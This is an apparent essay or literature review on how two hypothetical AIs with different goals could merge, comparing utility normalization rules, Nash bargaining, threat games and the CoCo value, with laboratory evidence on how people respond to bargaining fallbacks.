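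They think range normalization fails this test badly. In their example, Sophie has 99 percent confidence in a form of utilitarianism whose best and worst outcomes are ten billion happy lives and ten billion lives of agony, and 1 percent in a theory that forbids all lying. When a murderer comes to the door, Sophie could save her family by lying. Range normalization makes one lie as bad as ten billion lives of agony, so she has to tell the truth. The method gives a theory that sorts everything into perfect and terrible far more influence over ordinary decisions than one that makes fine distinctions.

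Their own rule divides each utility function by its standard deviation, which measures how far its values typically lie from their average:

normalized utility = (utility − average) / standard deviation

One argument for normalizing by the standard deviation is geometric. A function that gives every option the same utility doesn't affect which option has the highest total, so a function's influence could be measured by its distance from the nearest function of that kind. If there are n options, their utilities are the coordinates of a point in n-dimensional space, and the straight-line distance is proportional to the standard deviation. Other measures of distance lead to other rules. Counting only the largest difference in any coordinate leads back to range normalization, and adding up the sizes of all the differences leads to a rule based on the average distance from the median. MacAskill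 and colleagues prefer the straight-line distance, but admit that it isn't obviously the correct one here.

Their other argument comes from voting theory. If we know nothing about the rest of the sum and give one function a tiny amount of extra weight, we can expect the decision to improve by that function's own measure. Under their assumptions, only variance normalization makes this expected improvement the same for every function. Squares appear because a bigger gap between two options makes a function more likely to tip the choice between them and also makes the resulting improvement larger.

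Applying the rule to A and B requires choosing which outcomes to average over. If every value of x counts equally, the average of √x is 2/3 and the average of its square is 1/2, so the variance of A's utility is 1/2 − 4/9 = 1/18. The variance of B's is 1/12. Dividing by the standard deviations gives a = √18 and b = √12, and the successor spends 37.5 percent on paperclips. A does better than under range normalization because most values of √x are bunched near the top of the range, so the rule stretches A's scale more than B's.

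Changing the rule can matter much more than this. Suppose B faces an AI that cares only about getting at least 60 percent of the resources, like those in Dai's staples example. The equal-range rule gives that AI 60 percent, while the equal-variance rule gives it nothing, though only by a narrow margin.

The assumption that every value of x counts equally is also open to dispute. An all-paperclip universe could come in countless versions that differ only in how the paperclips are arranged, which neither party cares about. If such versions make up half the options and the rest are spread evenly over x, A's share rises from 37.5 to 47 percent. If versions of the all-thumbtack universe make up half the options instead, A's share falls to 19 percent.

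MacAskill and colleagues propose counting options by the decision-maker's fundamental prior, the probabilities it would assign before it had any evidence. A single person has only one such prior, but A and B may have different ones. They reasonably say that aggregating different people's preferences requires one fixed set of probabilities anyway, but A and B would still have to agree on that set.

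They can't avoid the problem by normalizing separately for each decision, over only the options available. The paper proves that any such rule can produce cycles, choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A. The successor therefore needs one scale for every decision it might face, and its makers can't list all of those decisions in advance.

### Willingness to pay

Armstrong noticed that most of these rules have the same structure. In *Normalising utility as willingness to pay* (2019), each party can give up some of its own utility to replace one way of making decisions with another, and the most it would give up becomes its unit of utility. For range normalization, the party gives up utility to take control from an enemy that wants the worst possible outcome for it. In another version, it gives up utility to take over from a process that chooses at random. Variance normalization doesn't fit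 the pattern because it depends on the square of the utilities.

The table shows what A gets if each quantity is set to the same value for both parties. For rules that use an average, every value of x counts equally.

| Quantity made equal | Share spent on paperclips |
|---|---|
| Best minus average | 56% |
| Average distance from the median | 41% |
| Average difference between two random options | 39% |
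| Standard deviation | 37.5% |
| Best minus worst | 25% |
| Average minus worst | 14% |

A will argue for the rule at the top of the table and B for the rule at the bottom. There are good reasons to reject both. MacAskill and colleagues point out that these two rules treat a theory with a few terrible options differently from its mirror image with a few wonderful ones. But the remaining rules still put 25 to 41 percent into paperclips, and each makes the parties equal in some reasonable sense.

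### The slug and the galaxy

None of the rules in the table takes account of power. In *Gains from trade* (2013), Armstrong imagines a republic that spans the galaxy and a slug that may or may not own one leaf. Normalizing their utilities in the abstract and adding them would devote a large part of the galaxy's production to satisfying the slug, and the republic would never agree to this.

Armstrong's alternative is the Mutual Worth solution. It starts from a default point, which is what each party gets without a deal, and takes as the unit what a party would gain by controlling all of the other's decisions:

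normalized utility = (utility − default) / (utility with full control − default)

Suppose each utility function is divided by the most its owner could gain, and the successor then maximizes the plain sum. The republic could gain at most a leaf and the slug could gain a galaxy, so the division makes the republic's utilities very large and the slug's very small. The weights are nominally equal, but the republic gets nearly everything because the scale already reflects the difference in power.

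Suppose the default for A and B is the war from the values handshake, worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B. Full control would be worth 0.4 more than this to A and 0.6 more to B, so the ratio of a to b is 1.5, and the successor spends 56 percent on paperclips. Both parties do a little better than they would by fighting.

However, the result is very sensitive to the odds. If A would win half the time, it gets 25 percent of the resources, which is worth exactly as much to it as the war. If A would win two thirds of the time, it gets all of the resources. Both sides gain only if A's chance of winning is between 50 and about 61 percent. Outside that range, one of them would rather fight.

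In the comments under *Gains from trade*, Dai found a similar problem with two parties, Alice and Carol, whose returns don't diminish. All the resources go to whichever of them owns slightly more. Another commenter added that Alice should then refuse a gift that would enrich them both but leave Carol slightly ahead. Armstrong replied that any rule that maximizes a sum will almost always choose one end of a straight frontier.

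Armstrong later proposed a related rule in *Best utility normalisation method to date?* (2019). Its baseline is a random dictator, chosen by a lottery that picks one party to get its way completely. This avoids defining a random choice among all possible options. But if the lottery favors A by 60 to 40 and the successor also weights the normalized utilities by 60 to 40, A's advantage counts twice, and in the example A gets the entire universe. Armstrong recognized the double counting but had no clean way to remove it.

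### Whether both parties gain

Treutlein studied normalized sums in a model of agents so far apart that they can't affect or contact each other. Each may still put some effort into the others' goals, reasoning that similar agents will probably do the same. Treutlein proved that if each agent's own frontier is smooth, the agents can reach the joint Pareto frontier only by all maximizing the same weighted sum. If two agents used different weights, each could do a little more of what it is relatively good at providing, and both would gain. Others had suggested that the agents get common weights by normalizing variance.

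Treutlein rejected this suggestion because it can leave an agent worse off than if it had never cooperated. In the example, both players get a utility of 0 if each pursues its own goals. Player 1 could instead take an action that lowers its own utility by 1 and raises player 2's by 3. The two utility functions have the same variance, so maximizing the normalized sum requires player 1 to take this action and requires nothing of player 2 in return.

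That example is not quite a fair test of normalization, because no outcome in it is better for both players than acting selfishly, so they had nothing to agree on. But the same thing happens when a good deal is available. If A would win a war with probability 0.6, both A and B prefer any merger that puts between 36 and 60 percent into paperclips to war. Range normalization puts in only 25 percent, so A would rather fight. Variance normalization puts in 37.5 percent, which gives A a utility of 0.61, barely better than war. If A's chance of winning were 0.65, it would refuse that merger too.

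Treutlein suspects this may be a problem for every method that doesn't directly pick an outcome on the frontier, and makes the same criticism of the Mutual Worth solution. Treutlein would choose the outcome first and derive the weights from it.

One can repair a normalization by having the successor consider only outcomes that both parties prefer to the default, as Armstrong suggested in reply to Dai. With range normalization, A then gets 36 percent, which is worth as much to A as war, so B receives the whole gain from avoiding war. A has no reason to refuse, but the default has determined A's share, and the normalization has determined only which party ends up no better off than under the default.

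Supporters of normalization can reply that equal say is a principle of fairness, not a prediction of what a selfish party would sign. Somebody who builds an AI to serve two groups could adopt it for good reasons, even if one group would have done better by fighting. It works especially well for moral uncertainty, because a moral theory can't leave the negotiations. But A could refuse to merge, and the rule's impartiality gives it no reason to accept less than it would get by refusing.

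Armstrong also adapts the impartial argument to appeal to selfish agents. Suppose one party to a deal gains ½ on the normalized scale and the other loses ¼. An agent equally likely to be on either side gains ⅛ on average, but would gain nothing under a rule that allows only deals that benefit both parties. Agents that expect many such encounters might therefore commit in advance to maximizing the sum, and accept some losses.

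This argument depends on the agents knowing very little about whom they will meet. In Dai's example, Alice is equally likely to meet Carol, who owns slightly more than she does, or Dave, who owns almost nothing. Under the Mutual Worth solution, she either loses everything or gains almost nothing. Armstrong answered that the argument assumed maximum ignorance, and that an agent with better information would look for the rule that suited it. Treutlein adds that even an agent that tries to set aside what it has learned has some prior beliefs, and will cooperate only if those beliefs lead it to expect a gain. Two AIs already discussing a merger know a great deal about each other, so the argument does not apply to them.

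### Doing without a common scale

The Nash bargaining solution picks the same outcome whatever units the parties use to measure utility, but it requires a disagreement point. Two other approaches also avoid normalizing utilities, but each has its own requirement.

The simplest way to put two utility functions on a common scale is to let the parties pay each other. In *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments*, a LessWrong post, Alice and Bob divide 100 tokens, which Alice can exchange for a cent each and Bob for $10 million each. If they can divide only the tokens, the standard bargaining solutions give each of them 50, so Alice ends up with 50 cents and Bob with $500 million. If they can also pay each other, Bob should take all the tokens and give Alice $500 million. Economists call utility transferable when the parties can pay each other in something that both value at a constant rate.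 Money then provides the common scale, and the parties can maximize the total and divide it.

One commenter doubted that half the money was a fair share for someone whose tokens were nearly worthless to her, so a common currency doesn't settle the division. There also has to be a common currency, but A and B own only resources for making paperclips and thumbtacks, and A doesn't value those at a constant rate.

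Gupta, Karabag and colleagues (2025) use no utility values in *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities*. Their mediator knows only which direction each party would most like to move in from any proposed outcome, and can estimate this by asking whether the party prefers one outcome to another. They prove that no method using only this information can always find the Nash or Kalai-Smorodinsky solution.

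Simply adding up the preferred directions doesn't work either. A always wants more paperclips and B always wants more thumbtacks, so the two directions cancel at every proposal and the process stops where it started. Gupta and colleagues therefore multiply each party's direction by that party's distance from its ideal outcome. If the current proposal is 20 percent paperclips, A is 80 percentage points from its ideal and B is 20, so the proposal moves toward paperclips. It settles at 50 percent, whether B's utility is 1−x or √(1−x).

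In one experiment, ten simulated agents chose positions on a plane. Squaring the utilities of half the agents, which kept the order of outcomes the same, shifted the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky outcomes heavily in favor of those agents, but the new method still gave a balanced result.

The method requires each party's ideal outcome and a distance measure that both parties accept. Such a measure is easy to find for positions on a plane, but for A and B, choosing one reopens the dispute over units in another form. If they describe each division by the square root of the paperclip share instead of the share itself, the halfway point moves from 50 percent paperclips to 25 percent.

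The method also ignores the parties' attitudes to risk and what each would get without a deal. It treats an agent with utility √x the same as an agent with utility x. Both rank every certain division in the same order, but only the first would give up some of its expected share to avoid a gamble. And if A expected to win a war with probability 0.8, it would turn down an even split, which is worth only 0.71 to it.

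## Setting the fallback: what each side gets if there is no merger

A and B can avoid a common scale by using a rule that measures what each gains over its disagreement point, or fallback. But the successor's goals then depend on what A and B could do to each other if they stayed separate.

### The Nash bargaining solution

The best-known rule of this kind comes from the mathematician John Nash. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, considered two people who could gain by cooperating in more than one way. Both are highly rational and equally skilled at bargaining, and each knows exactly what the other wants. Nash proposed that whatever they agree on should meet four conditions:

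1. Efficiency. No other available outcome is better for both.
2. Scale invariance. The outcome doesn't change if one party changes the zero or the unit of its utilities.
3. Symmetry. If the two parties' situations are mirror images, they gain equally.
4. Independence of irrelevant alternatives. If the parties would choose an outcome from a large set, they still choose it when some of the other outcomes become unavailable.

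Only one rule meets all four. It selects the outcome that maximizes the product of the two gains,

(A's utility − A's fallback) × (B's utility − B's fallback)

The units drop out because doubling B's utilities doubles the product for every outcome, which leaves the best outcome where it was.

The proof also shows how the outcome determines the weights. Let P be the outcome with the largest product of gains, and rescale each party's utility so that its gain at P is 1. No available outcome can then have gains that add up to more than 2. If one did, a lottery that usually gave P and occasionally gave that outcome would have a product above 1, and P would not have the largest product. P therefore maximizes the sum of the rescaled gains. The real outcomes all fit inside a larger, symmetric set in which the gains still add up to no more than 2. By efficiency and symmetry, the parties would choose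 a gain of 1 each from this larger set. That outcome is P, which is in the real set, so by independence they choose P from the real set too.

Rescaling a party's utility in this way means dividing it by that party's gain. A successor built to carry out the Nash solution therefore weights each party's utility by 1 divided by that party's gain. The parties need to know the fallback and the outcome before they can calculate the weights.

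In Nash's own example, Bill and Jack barter without money. In the solution, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and Jack gives Bill a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 units of utility and Jack gains 5, so a merged agent would have to count each of Jack's units 2.4 times as heavily as each of Bill's. It would then assign all nine objects as the solution does, with Bill keeping his box and Jack keeping his hat. With equal weights, it would leave the ball with Bill and be indifferent about the whip, the bat and the hat. If those three stayed with their original owners, Jack would get only the book, which is worth as much to him as the pen, toy and knife he gave up.

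In the paperclip and thumbtack example, suppose again that the alternative to a merger is a war that destroys nothing and that A wins with probability 0.6. The fallback is 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. On the quarter-circle frontier, the weights are in the same ratio as the utilities, and in the Nash solution they are also in the ratio of 1 over the gains. Both can be true only if

A's utility × A's gain = B's utility × B's gain

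This happens when 61 percent of the resources go to paperclips. A's utility is then 0.78, a gain of 0.18, and B's is 0.625, a gain of 0.225. A's weight is about 0.56.

The fallback alone only keeps A's share between 36 and 84 percent. The four conditions select a single share within that range, but A could object to one of them, symmetry, which Nash justified as expressing equal bargaining skill. Without symmetry, one can raise A's gain to the power θ and B's to the power 1−θ before multiplying, with any θ between 0 and 1. As θ rises from 0 to 1, A's share rises from 36 to 84 percent. If A considers itself the better negotiator, it can argue for a high θ, and then A and B are bargaining over θ.

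Nash's 1950 draft of *Two-Person Cooperative Games* also derives the solution from a model of the negotiation itself, rather than from conditions on the outcome. In the published version of that model, each party names a demand, and both get their fallbacks if the demands are incompatible. Every efficient split that beats the fallback is then an equilibrium, meaning that neither party can do better by changing its demand alone. Nash made the parties slightly unsure about which pairs of demands are compatible. As this uncertainty shrinks to zero, only the split with the largest product remains. A party that asks for a little more risks losing its whole gain, so the one with more to lose has to be more careful.

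This answers A better than an appeal to symmetry does, because it starts from what selfish negotiators would do. But it still treats the two sides alike, since both make their demands at the same time and face the same uncertainty.

### Odds of victory as weights

The values handshake skips all of this and gives each side's values a weight equal to its chance of winning. One reader of the proposal asked where these ratios are supposed to come from and found the usual answer unsatisfying. A small difference in strength can produce a large difference in the odds, and superintelligent AIs would presumably keep improving their forecasts of who would win.

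The table compares both readings of the odds, as shares of the resources and as weights, with the Nash solution for a war that destroys nothing.

| A's chance of winning | Paperclip shares both prefer to war | Odds as shares | Odds as weights | Nash solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 25–75% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.60 | 36–84% | 60% | 69% | 61% |
| 0.80 | 64–96% | 80% | 94% | 82% |
| 0.95 | 90–99.8% | 95% | 99.7% | 96% |

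Both readings always beat war in this example. Using the odds as weights raises both utilities above their war levels by the same percentage, 39 percent when the odds are 60-40. When B is weak, this leaves B only a little better off than war, even though equal percentage gains sound fair, because B's war utility is so low.

Using the odds as shares is safe in a much wider range of cases than using them as weights. If returns diminish, a certain 40 percent of the resources is always worth at least as much as a 40 percent chance of everything. Suppose, though, that the odds are used as weights and each agent's utility is its share raised to the power 0.7 instead of its square root. Weights of 60-40 would then leave B with 21 percent of the resources, which is worth 0.33 to it, and B would rather fight for an expected 0.4. Alexander's proposal can fail in this way if the successor is to maximize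 a weighted sum, because it then has to use the odds as weights.

Neither reading works if an agent has increasing returns to resources. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, gives the example of an agent that wants to build one enormous happy brain and values it by the square of its size. Half of all matter is worth a quarter as much to this agent as all of it, so the agent prefers a 50% chance of getting everything to a guaranteed half. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare.

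The odds of winning also don't reflect how much a war would destroy. Suppose A still wins with probability 0.6, but the war destroys half the resources. The fallbacks fall to about 0.42 and 0.28, and the range of A's shares that both sides prefer to war widens to between 18 and 92 percent. The Nash solution gives A 57 percent instead of 61, because A's advantage in a war is worth less when there is less to win.

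The damage a war would do matters most when the forecasts are good. If both AIs were certain that A would win a war that destroyed nothing, A would have no reason to offer B anything. If the same war would destroy half the resources, A's fallback is 0.71 and B's is 0, and the Nash solution gives B 18 percent of the resources. B gets this share because A would lose resources by fighting, so a successor that divided the resources only by the odds of winning would give B too little.

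### A fallback or only a way out

All these figures assume that failed talks lead straight to war. A and B might instead keep talking for as long as they like, and either could start a war by walking out.

Ray and Vohra (2024), in *Nash Bargaining with Coalitional Threats*, distinguish the disagreement payoff from an outside option. The disagreement payoff is what a party gets while no arrangement is in place, and Nash's rule subtracts it before dividing the gain. An outside option is what a party gets by leaving to act on its own. In their solution, it affects the outcome only if the agreement would otherwise give that party less. They take the distinction partly from Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), who called the two approaches "split-the-difference" and "deal-me-out" and found experimental support for the second.

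The difference is large in the running example. Suppose neither AI can make anything while the talks continue, so both get 0 until they agree or one walks out. Without the option of war, the Nash solution is an even split, worth 0.71 to each. If A has a 60 percent chance of winning a war, walking out is worth only 0.6 to it. A would not carry out a threat to leave an even split, so it gets 50 percent of the resources instead of the 61 percent it would get if the war payoffs were subtracted. The odds of winning change the split only when A's chance passes 71 percent. At 80 percent, A gets 64 percent of the resources, just enough to keep it from walking out, while subtracting the war payoffs would give it 82 percent.

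So A benefits from making war the automatic result of failed talks, and B benefits from keeping the talks open. They may well disagree about whether failure would mean war or more talks, and this disagreement can shift a larger share of the universe between them than a dispute about the exact odds.

A commenter under *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, a LessWrong post by the pseudonymous writer Diffractor, suggested that the disagreement point should be whatever actually happens when bargaining breaks down. The commenter also noted a problem with this, since nobody finds out how a conflict would have gone if the parties avoid it. One could learn from cases where agreement failed, but two AIs that control everything between them may have no such cases to study.

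### Choosing a threat

In Nash's 1950 setting, neither person can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent. That describes two traders who can each walk away from a deal, but not two armed AIs. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended the theory to situations where threats can play a role.

Abreu and Pearce (2007), in *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts*, describe the extended game as having two stages. The players first choose threats independently, and the two threats together determine what each gets if there is no agreement. They then receive the Nash solution calculated from that fallback. Since the second stage always ends on the Pareto frontier, a threat that gets one player more leaves the other with less. Nash showed that the game has an equilibrium and that every equilibrium gives the players the same payoffs.

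Suppose that without a merger, A and B would stay at peace but guard against each other so heavily that only 9 percent of the resources would go to each one's goal, giving each a utility of 0.3. Because these fallbacks are equal, A and B would agree on an even split. Now suppose A already owns a device that could hurt B without lowering A's own utility.

| What A's device would do | A's fallback | B's fallback | Share spent on paperclips | A's weight |
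|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.3 | 0.3 | 50% | 0.50 |
| Destroy half of what B values | 0.3 | 0.15 | 56% | 0.53 |
| Stop all thumbtack production | 0.3 | 0 | 62% | 0.56 |
| Also destroy thumbtacks that already exist | 0.3 | −1 | 84% | 0.70 |
| Do something ten times worse than that | 0.3 | −10 | 99.5% | 0.94 |

The two AIs agree to merge, so A never uses the device and no longer needs it. But for as long as the successor exists, it makes more paperclips than it would have if A had not had the device. The second row is the button from the earlier objection to the handshake. A could own that button even if it had no chance of winning a war.

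The worse B's fallback is, the more B gains from any agreement, and the rule gives B a smaller share because of that gain. If B's fallback is bad enough, A can get almost everything. B's potential loss affects the split even if A would gain nothing by inflicting it.

A threat can work even if carrying it out would hurt the party that makes it. In the Nash solution, the two gains are equal once each is multiplied by that party's weight. A therefore improves its position whenever its threat raises

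A's weight × A's fallback − B's weight × B's fallback

With equal weights, A gains from a threat that would reduce its own utility by 0.1 and B's by 0.2. The threat moves the fallback from 0.3 for each to 0.2 for A and 0.1 for B, which raises A's share from 50 to 54 percent. A threat that would reduce both utilities by 0.2 does not raise A's share.

Now suppose both can make threats. A can threaten to cut B's fallback by 0.3 without lowering its own. B can threaten to cut A's fallback by 0.2, but carrying out the threat would lower B's own fallback by 0.1. The table shows the share that goes to paperclips.

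| | B makes no threat | B threatens |
|---|---|---|
| A makes no threat | 50% | 46% |
| A threatens | 62% | 57% |

Each side does better by threatening, whatever the other does, so both threaten and A gets 57 percent. If their weapons matched exactly, the threats would cancel out and the split would be even again, however terrible the weapons were.

If the talks failed, B would lose 0.1 by carrying out its threat to hurt A, and by then it would have nothing to gain from doing so. Nash's game therefore works only if the players are bound to carry out the threats they choose. Diffractor finds the resulting fallback suspicious, since the other side picks a strategy it doesn't like only because it expects you to give in. If negotiations sometimes failed, it would wish it had committed to something else.

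Abreu and Pearce's 2007 paper offers a partial reply. Its two players both act and bargain in every period, so a threat is how a player behaves during the talks. At any point they can sign an enforceable contract that governs everything they do afterward, which is close to what a merger does. With fully rational players, almost any efficient division could be an equilibrium. Abreu and Pearce add a small chance that either player is a stubborn type that follows some fixed strategy, and let that chance shrink toward zero. A rational player can then secure almost exactly its payoff from Nash's threat game by imitating a type that always demands that payoff, accepts nothing less, and carries out Nash's recommended threat in every period until the other side gives in.

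Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, give Nash's original game a firmer foundation by working out a suggestion Nash made but did not pursue. They apply the same reasoning to games without a final period, and argue that enforcing threats is much less of a problem there than in the one-shot version. This seems right for threats a party can carry out gradually, such as jamming the other's factories. The argument is less reassuring for a weapon that works only once, because a party that has fired it has nothing left to threaten with.

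These results make it harder to dismiss the threat game as a quirk of Nash's assumptions, but they depend on stubborn types being possible. Two AIs that can read each other's code might be able to rule such types out. The results would then no longer support the prediction, and it isn't clear what would replace it.

### Threats when the parties can pay each other

Calculating the effect of threats is simplest when utility is transferable. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, point out that the main solutions for games with threats all give the same answer in this case, though they differ otherwise. They call this answer the cooperative-competitive value, or CoCo value.

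To calculate the CoCo value, one splits the game into two. In the cooperative game, both players receive the average of their two payoffs, so both choose whatever makes the total largest. In the competitive game, each receives half the difference between its own payoff and the other's, so one player's gain is the other's loss. A player's CoCo value is the sum of its payoffs from playing each game as well as possible.

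Their example has two hot-dog vendors in a beach town, with 200 customers at the beach and 80 at the airport. The first vendor makes $3 per customer and the second makes $1. If they choose the same place, they share its customers equally. If each chooses independently, both go to the beach, and they make $300 and $100. Their combined earnings would be highest if the first took the beach and the second took the airport, where they would make $600 and $80 respectively.

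The highest combined profit is $680, so the cooperative game gives each vendor $340. In the competitive game both go to the beach, where their profits differ by $200, so the first vendor gets $100 and the second loses $100. The CoCo values are therefore $440 and $240. The first vendor takes the beach and pays the second $160 to stay at the airport.

Without payments, the Nash solution from the same fallback is to toss a coin each day to decide who gets the beach. Their average profits are then $420 and $140. With payments, they can maximize their total profit and then divide it.

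Under the same calculation, a player can be paid for not carrying out a threat. Suppose A has an option that would cost A nothing and cost B $1,000, and the two have no other dealings. Their highest combined payoff is $0, which they get if A doesn't use the option. In the competitive game A uses it, and half the difference between their payoffs is $500. B therefore pays A $500 not to use it. If using the option would cost A $200, the payment falls to $400. Diffractor uses the version where the option costs A nothing to argue that adopting the CoCo value gives everyone a reason to invent nastier ways of hurting their opponents, and then looks for rules that reward this less.

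Kalai and Kalai proved that the CoCo value is the only solution that satisfies five conditions. One is that a player who gains an extra option can't end up with a lower value. This makes sense for an arbiter who wants players to reveal everything they can do. But the condition also covers options to hurt somebody, so a player who gains one can't end up with a lower value either.

Kalai and Kalai state that the players need binding agreements and side payments, and must care only about the expected amount of money. Two merging AIs would meet the first condition, but A and B have no money, and their returns diminish. For them, the weights act as a local exchange rate between the two utilities. This rate changes as the outcome moves along the frontier, so making B's fallback steadily worse doesn't raise A's share at a steady rate.

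Harsanyi had already dealt with this in 1963 by extending Nash's threat game to any number of players, with or without payments between them. For every way of dividing the players into two opposing groups, each group chooses the threat that maximizes its own weighted utility minus the other group's. The members of each group divide what they get according to the Nash solution. The same weights must apply in all of these hypothetical conflicts and in the final agreement. The weights and the threats depend on each other, so the parties can't settle the weights before considering threats.

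In *Cooperative strategic games*, Kohlberg and Neyman present a value for games with many players that reflects their ability to make threats. It coincides with the solution of Shapley, Nash and Harsanyi when everyone has complete information, and with the Kalais' solution when there are two players, even if each has private information.

Adding players changes what a threat is worth. Suppose payments are possible and A has a single weapon that would cost B and C $1,000 each. The value gives A about $667 in total, or $333 from each, whereas A would collect $500 from either one if the other were absent. A collects less because, in the imagined conflicts where A is allied with one of them against the other, firing the weapon would hurt A's own side as much as the enemy, so the threat adds nothing to A's payment. If the weapon can hit only B, B pays $500 and C pays nothing.

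A merger of several AIs would normally need everyone's consent, which makes a better fallback more valuable. *Legislative Bargaining with Heterogeneous Disagreement Values* (Miller, Montero and Vanberg, 2017) studies groups in which a failed round of talks may end the negotiations for good. Under unanimity, a member with a better fallback always gets more. Under any rule that lets a smaller majority decide, a better fallback can lower a member's expected payoff, because the majority has a reason to leave out whoever would demand the most.

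### Whether power has to decide

Tomasik concludes that compromises are "necessarily weighted by power", even if this offends our intuitions about fairness. The argument begins with two movements racing to control the first artificial general intelligence. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, and animal welfarists want to remove most of the suffering in them. Each has an even chance of winning and values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so the race has an expected value of 50 for each.

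Both sides can do better if the welfarists remove the animals the ecologists care about least, such as insects that larger animals don't depend on, and keep some copies of everything to preserve diversity. Tomasik supposes that such a deal could be worth 60 to each side. How much each side can demand depends on its chance of winning if it kept fighting, which Tomasik expects to be roughly proportional to its money, political support, technology and other resources, along with its potential for growth.

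If a party is growing, its fallback depends on how strong it will become. A party that expects to be stronger later has a reason to refuse a merger that matches its present strength, but its forecast can be wrong. Tomasik compares a small but growing movement to a startup deciding whether to sell. Groupon refused a $5.75 billion offer from Google in 2010, but by 2012 the stock market valued the company at less than that.

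Tomasik also cites Fearon's earlier work on the causes of war for the idea that two states with perfect information should settle near their odds of victory. In the running example, the Nash solution recommends a similar split, at least for a costless war. Agents like A and B do both prefer some settlement to fighting, as Fearon argues, but it doesn't follow that they will settle near the odds. One reason to doubt that they will is the deal-me-out approach, which gives a party with a 60 percent chance of winning only half the resources.

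Whether Tomasik's conclusion holds depends on how unequal the parties are. If each has an even chance of winning a costless war, neither prefers war to a split that gives each side between 25 and 75 percent of the resources, and a principle that ignores power could choose any split in that range. If A's chance of winning is 95 percent, B has to accept less than 10 percent of the resources under any rule, because A can refuse anything worse than war.

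Threats set much looser limits. When A's device would cut B's fallback to −1, both parties still prefer an even split to no agreement. A's own fallback is no better than before, so A isn't forced to hold out for 84 percent. It gets that share only if both parties use a rule that counts the danger to B in A's favor. Tomasik's claim is therefore strong for what a party could win by fighting, but much weaker for harm it could do without gaining anything itself.

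### How closely people follow their fallbacks

Economists have tested in the laboratory whether people with better fallbacks get better bargains. When two people divide a sum of money and care only about how much they get on average, the standard solutions all imply that raising one person's fallback by £1 should give that person 50p more from the agreement and the other person 50p less.

Anbarci and Feltovich (2013), in *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?*, found that people respond to changes in the fallbacks only about half as much as predicted. Their subjects played against changing opponents and knew the sum at stake and both fallbacks. The experimenters drew each fallback at random in every round, between 5 and 45 percent of the sum. In one version, the two players made simultaneous demands and got only their fallbacks if the demands exceeded the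 sum. The combined response to the two fallbacks was about 40 percent of the prediction. In another version, the players could exchange offers freely until time ran out, and the response was about 60 percent of the prediction.

The gap persisted in later rounds and with moderately different stakes. Anbarci and Feltovich show that a simple model in which people also care about what others get can explain the gap, but risk aversion within standard models can't.

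Other researchers found a similar pattern with different games. Kahn and Murnighan (1993) had subjects take turns making offers, and varied five features of the game, including one side's outside option and the chance that talks would break down. Subjects responded 48 to 88 percent as strongly as predicted, depending on the measure. Fischer, Güth and Pull (2007) let each person submit an ambitious demand and a more modest one in reserve, and found that people responded to the fallbacks about three quarters as strongly as predicted.

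Hoffman and Spitzer (1982) found the most extreme result: many of their subjects split the money equally even though this left one side well below its fallback. But the subjects bargained face to face and had to sign a record of the agreement together, so embarrassment may explain much of this.

In a later experiment, reported in *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?* (2017), Anbarci and Feltovich had 176 people at the University of Aberdeen earn their fallbacks. Each subject spent five minutes turning strings of letters into numbers for 15p a string. They then bargained over £10 with someone who had done an easier or harder version of the task. In about a quarter of the pairs, one person had earned a fallback of more than £5, so an equal split would have left that person worse off than with no deal.

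This made a large difference. The table shows how strongly agreements responded to the two fallbacks, as a percentage of the theoretical prediction.

| Form of bargaining | Both fallbacks below half | One fallback above half |
|---|---|---|
| One simultaneous demand each | 25% | 72% |
| Free exchange of offers for two minutes | 68% | 87% |

When both fallbacks were below half the total, equal splits made up 54 percent of the agreements reached by simultaneous demands and 42 percent of those reached by free bargaining. When one fallback was above half, they made up only 5 and 8 percent, respectively. People seem to favor an equal split unless it gives one of them less than their fallback. With free bargaining and a fallback above half, Anbarci and Feltovich couldn't rule out that people exploited their position fully.

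Neither simple theory fits all of these results. With free bargaining, people responded fairly strongly to fallbacks below half, which they would have ignored if they used fallbacks only as a lower limit. But they did not respond fully throughout, as they would have if they split the difference in the way the standard solutions recommend.

Many pairs also failed to agree, although every pair had something to gain. About 38 percent of the pairs that made simultaneous demands ended up with their fallbacks, as did 20 percent of the pairs that could exchange offers.

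It is hard to know how much of this would apply to AIs. The subjects shared a habit of splitting things equally, which an AI that wants only paperclips might lack. But an even split helps people partly because both sides can easily think of it, and that could also help two AIs that need to coordinate. With 60-40 odds and a costless war, an even split is still better than war for both A and B, so they could still agree to it.

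We can also learn little about threats from these experiments, because participants got their fallbacks by chance or through work, and nobody could get a better deal by making the other person's fallback worse. People who accept that a partner with a better alternative deserves somewhat more might react differently to a partner who has found a way to hurt them.

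## Choosing a rule that does not reward threats

Under both Nash's rule and the CoCo value, A gets more when B has more to lose from failed talks, even if A would gain nothing by hurting B. Two AIs that disliked this could agree to set their weights by a rule that gives neither an advantage for being able to harm the other. Such rules exist, at least for simple cases, but each lacks some property that bargaining theorists had taken for granted.

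### The axiom behind the threats

In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, Diffractor looks for the condition that makes the CoCo value reward threats. The CoCo value is the only rule that meets Kalai and Kalai's five conditions, so anyone who dislikes it has to reject at least one. Diffractor rejects the condition that gaining an extra option never lowers a player's value.

To see how this condition makes threats pay, take again the option that would cost A nothing and B $1,000, for which the CoCo value has B pay $500. The argument for the $500 runs as follows:

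1. Suppose A had no choice and was bound to use the weapon. If B had a button that gave both of them their CoCo payoffs instead, B would press it, because losing $500 is better than losing $1,000. A would get $500.
2. Now give A the choice of not using the weapon. An extra option can't lower A's value, so A still gets at least $500.
3. Take away B's button. It was redundant, because A can hold fire and B can pay $500 without it. So A's value is still at least $500.

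The same reasoning from B's side shows that B loses no more than $500, which leaves the CoCo value as the only possibility.

Diffractor objects to the second step. It makes sense to give up a lot to escape a disaster that the other party can't prevent, but it doesn't follow that B should concede as much to somebody who could choose not to cause one.

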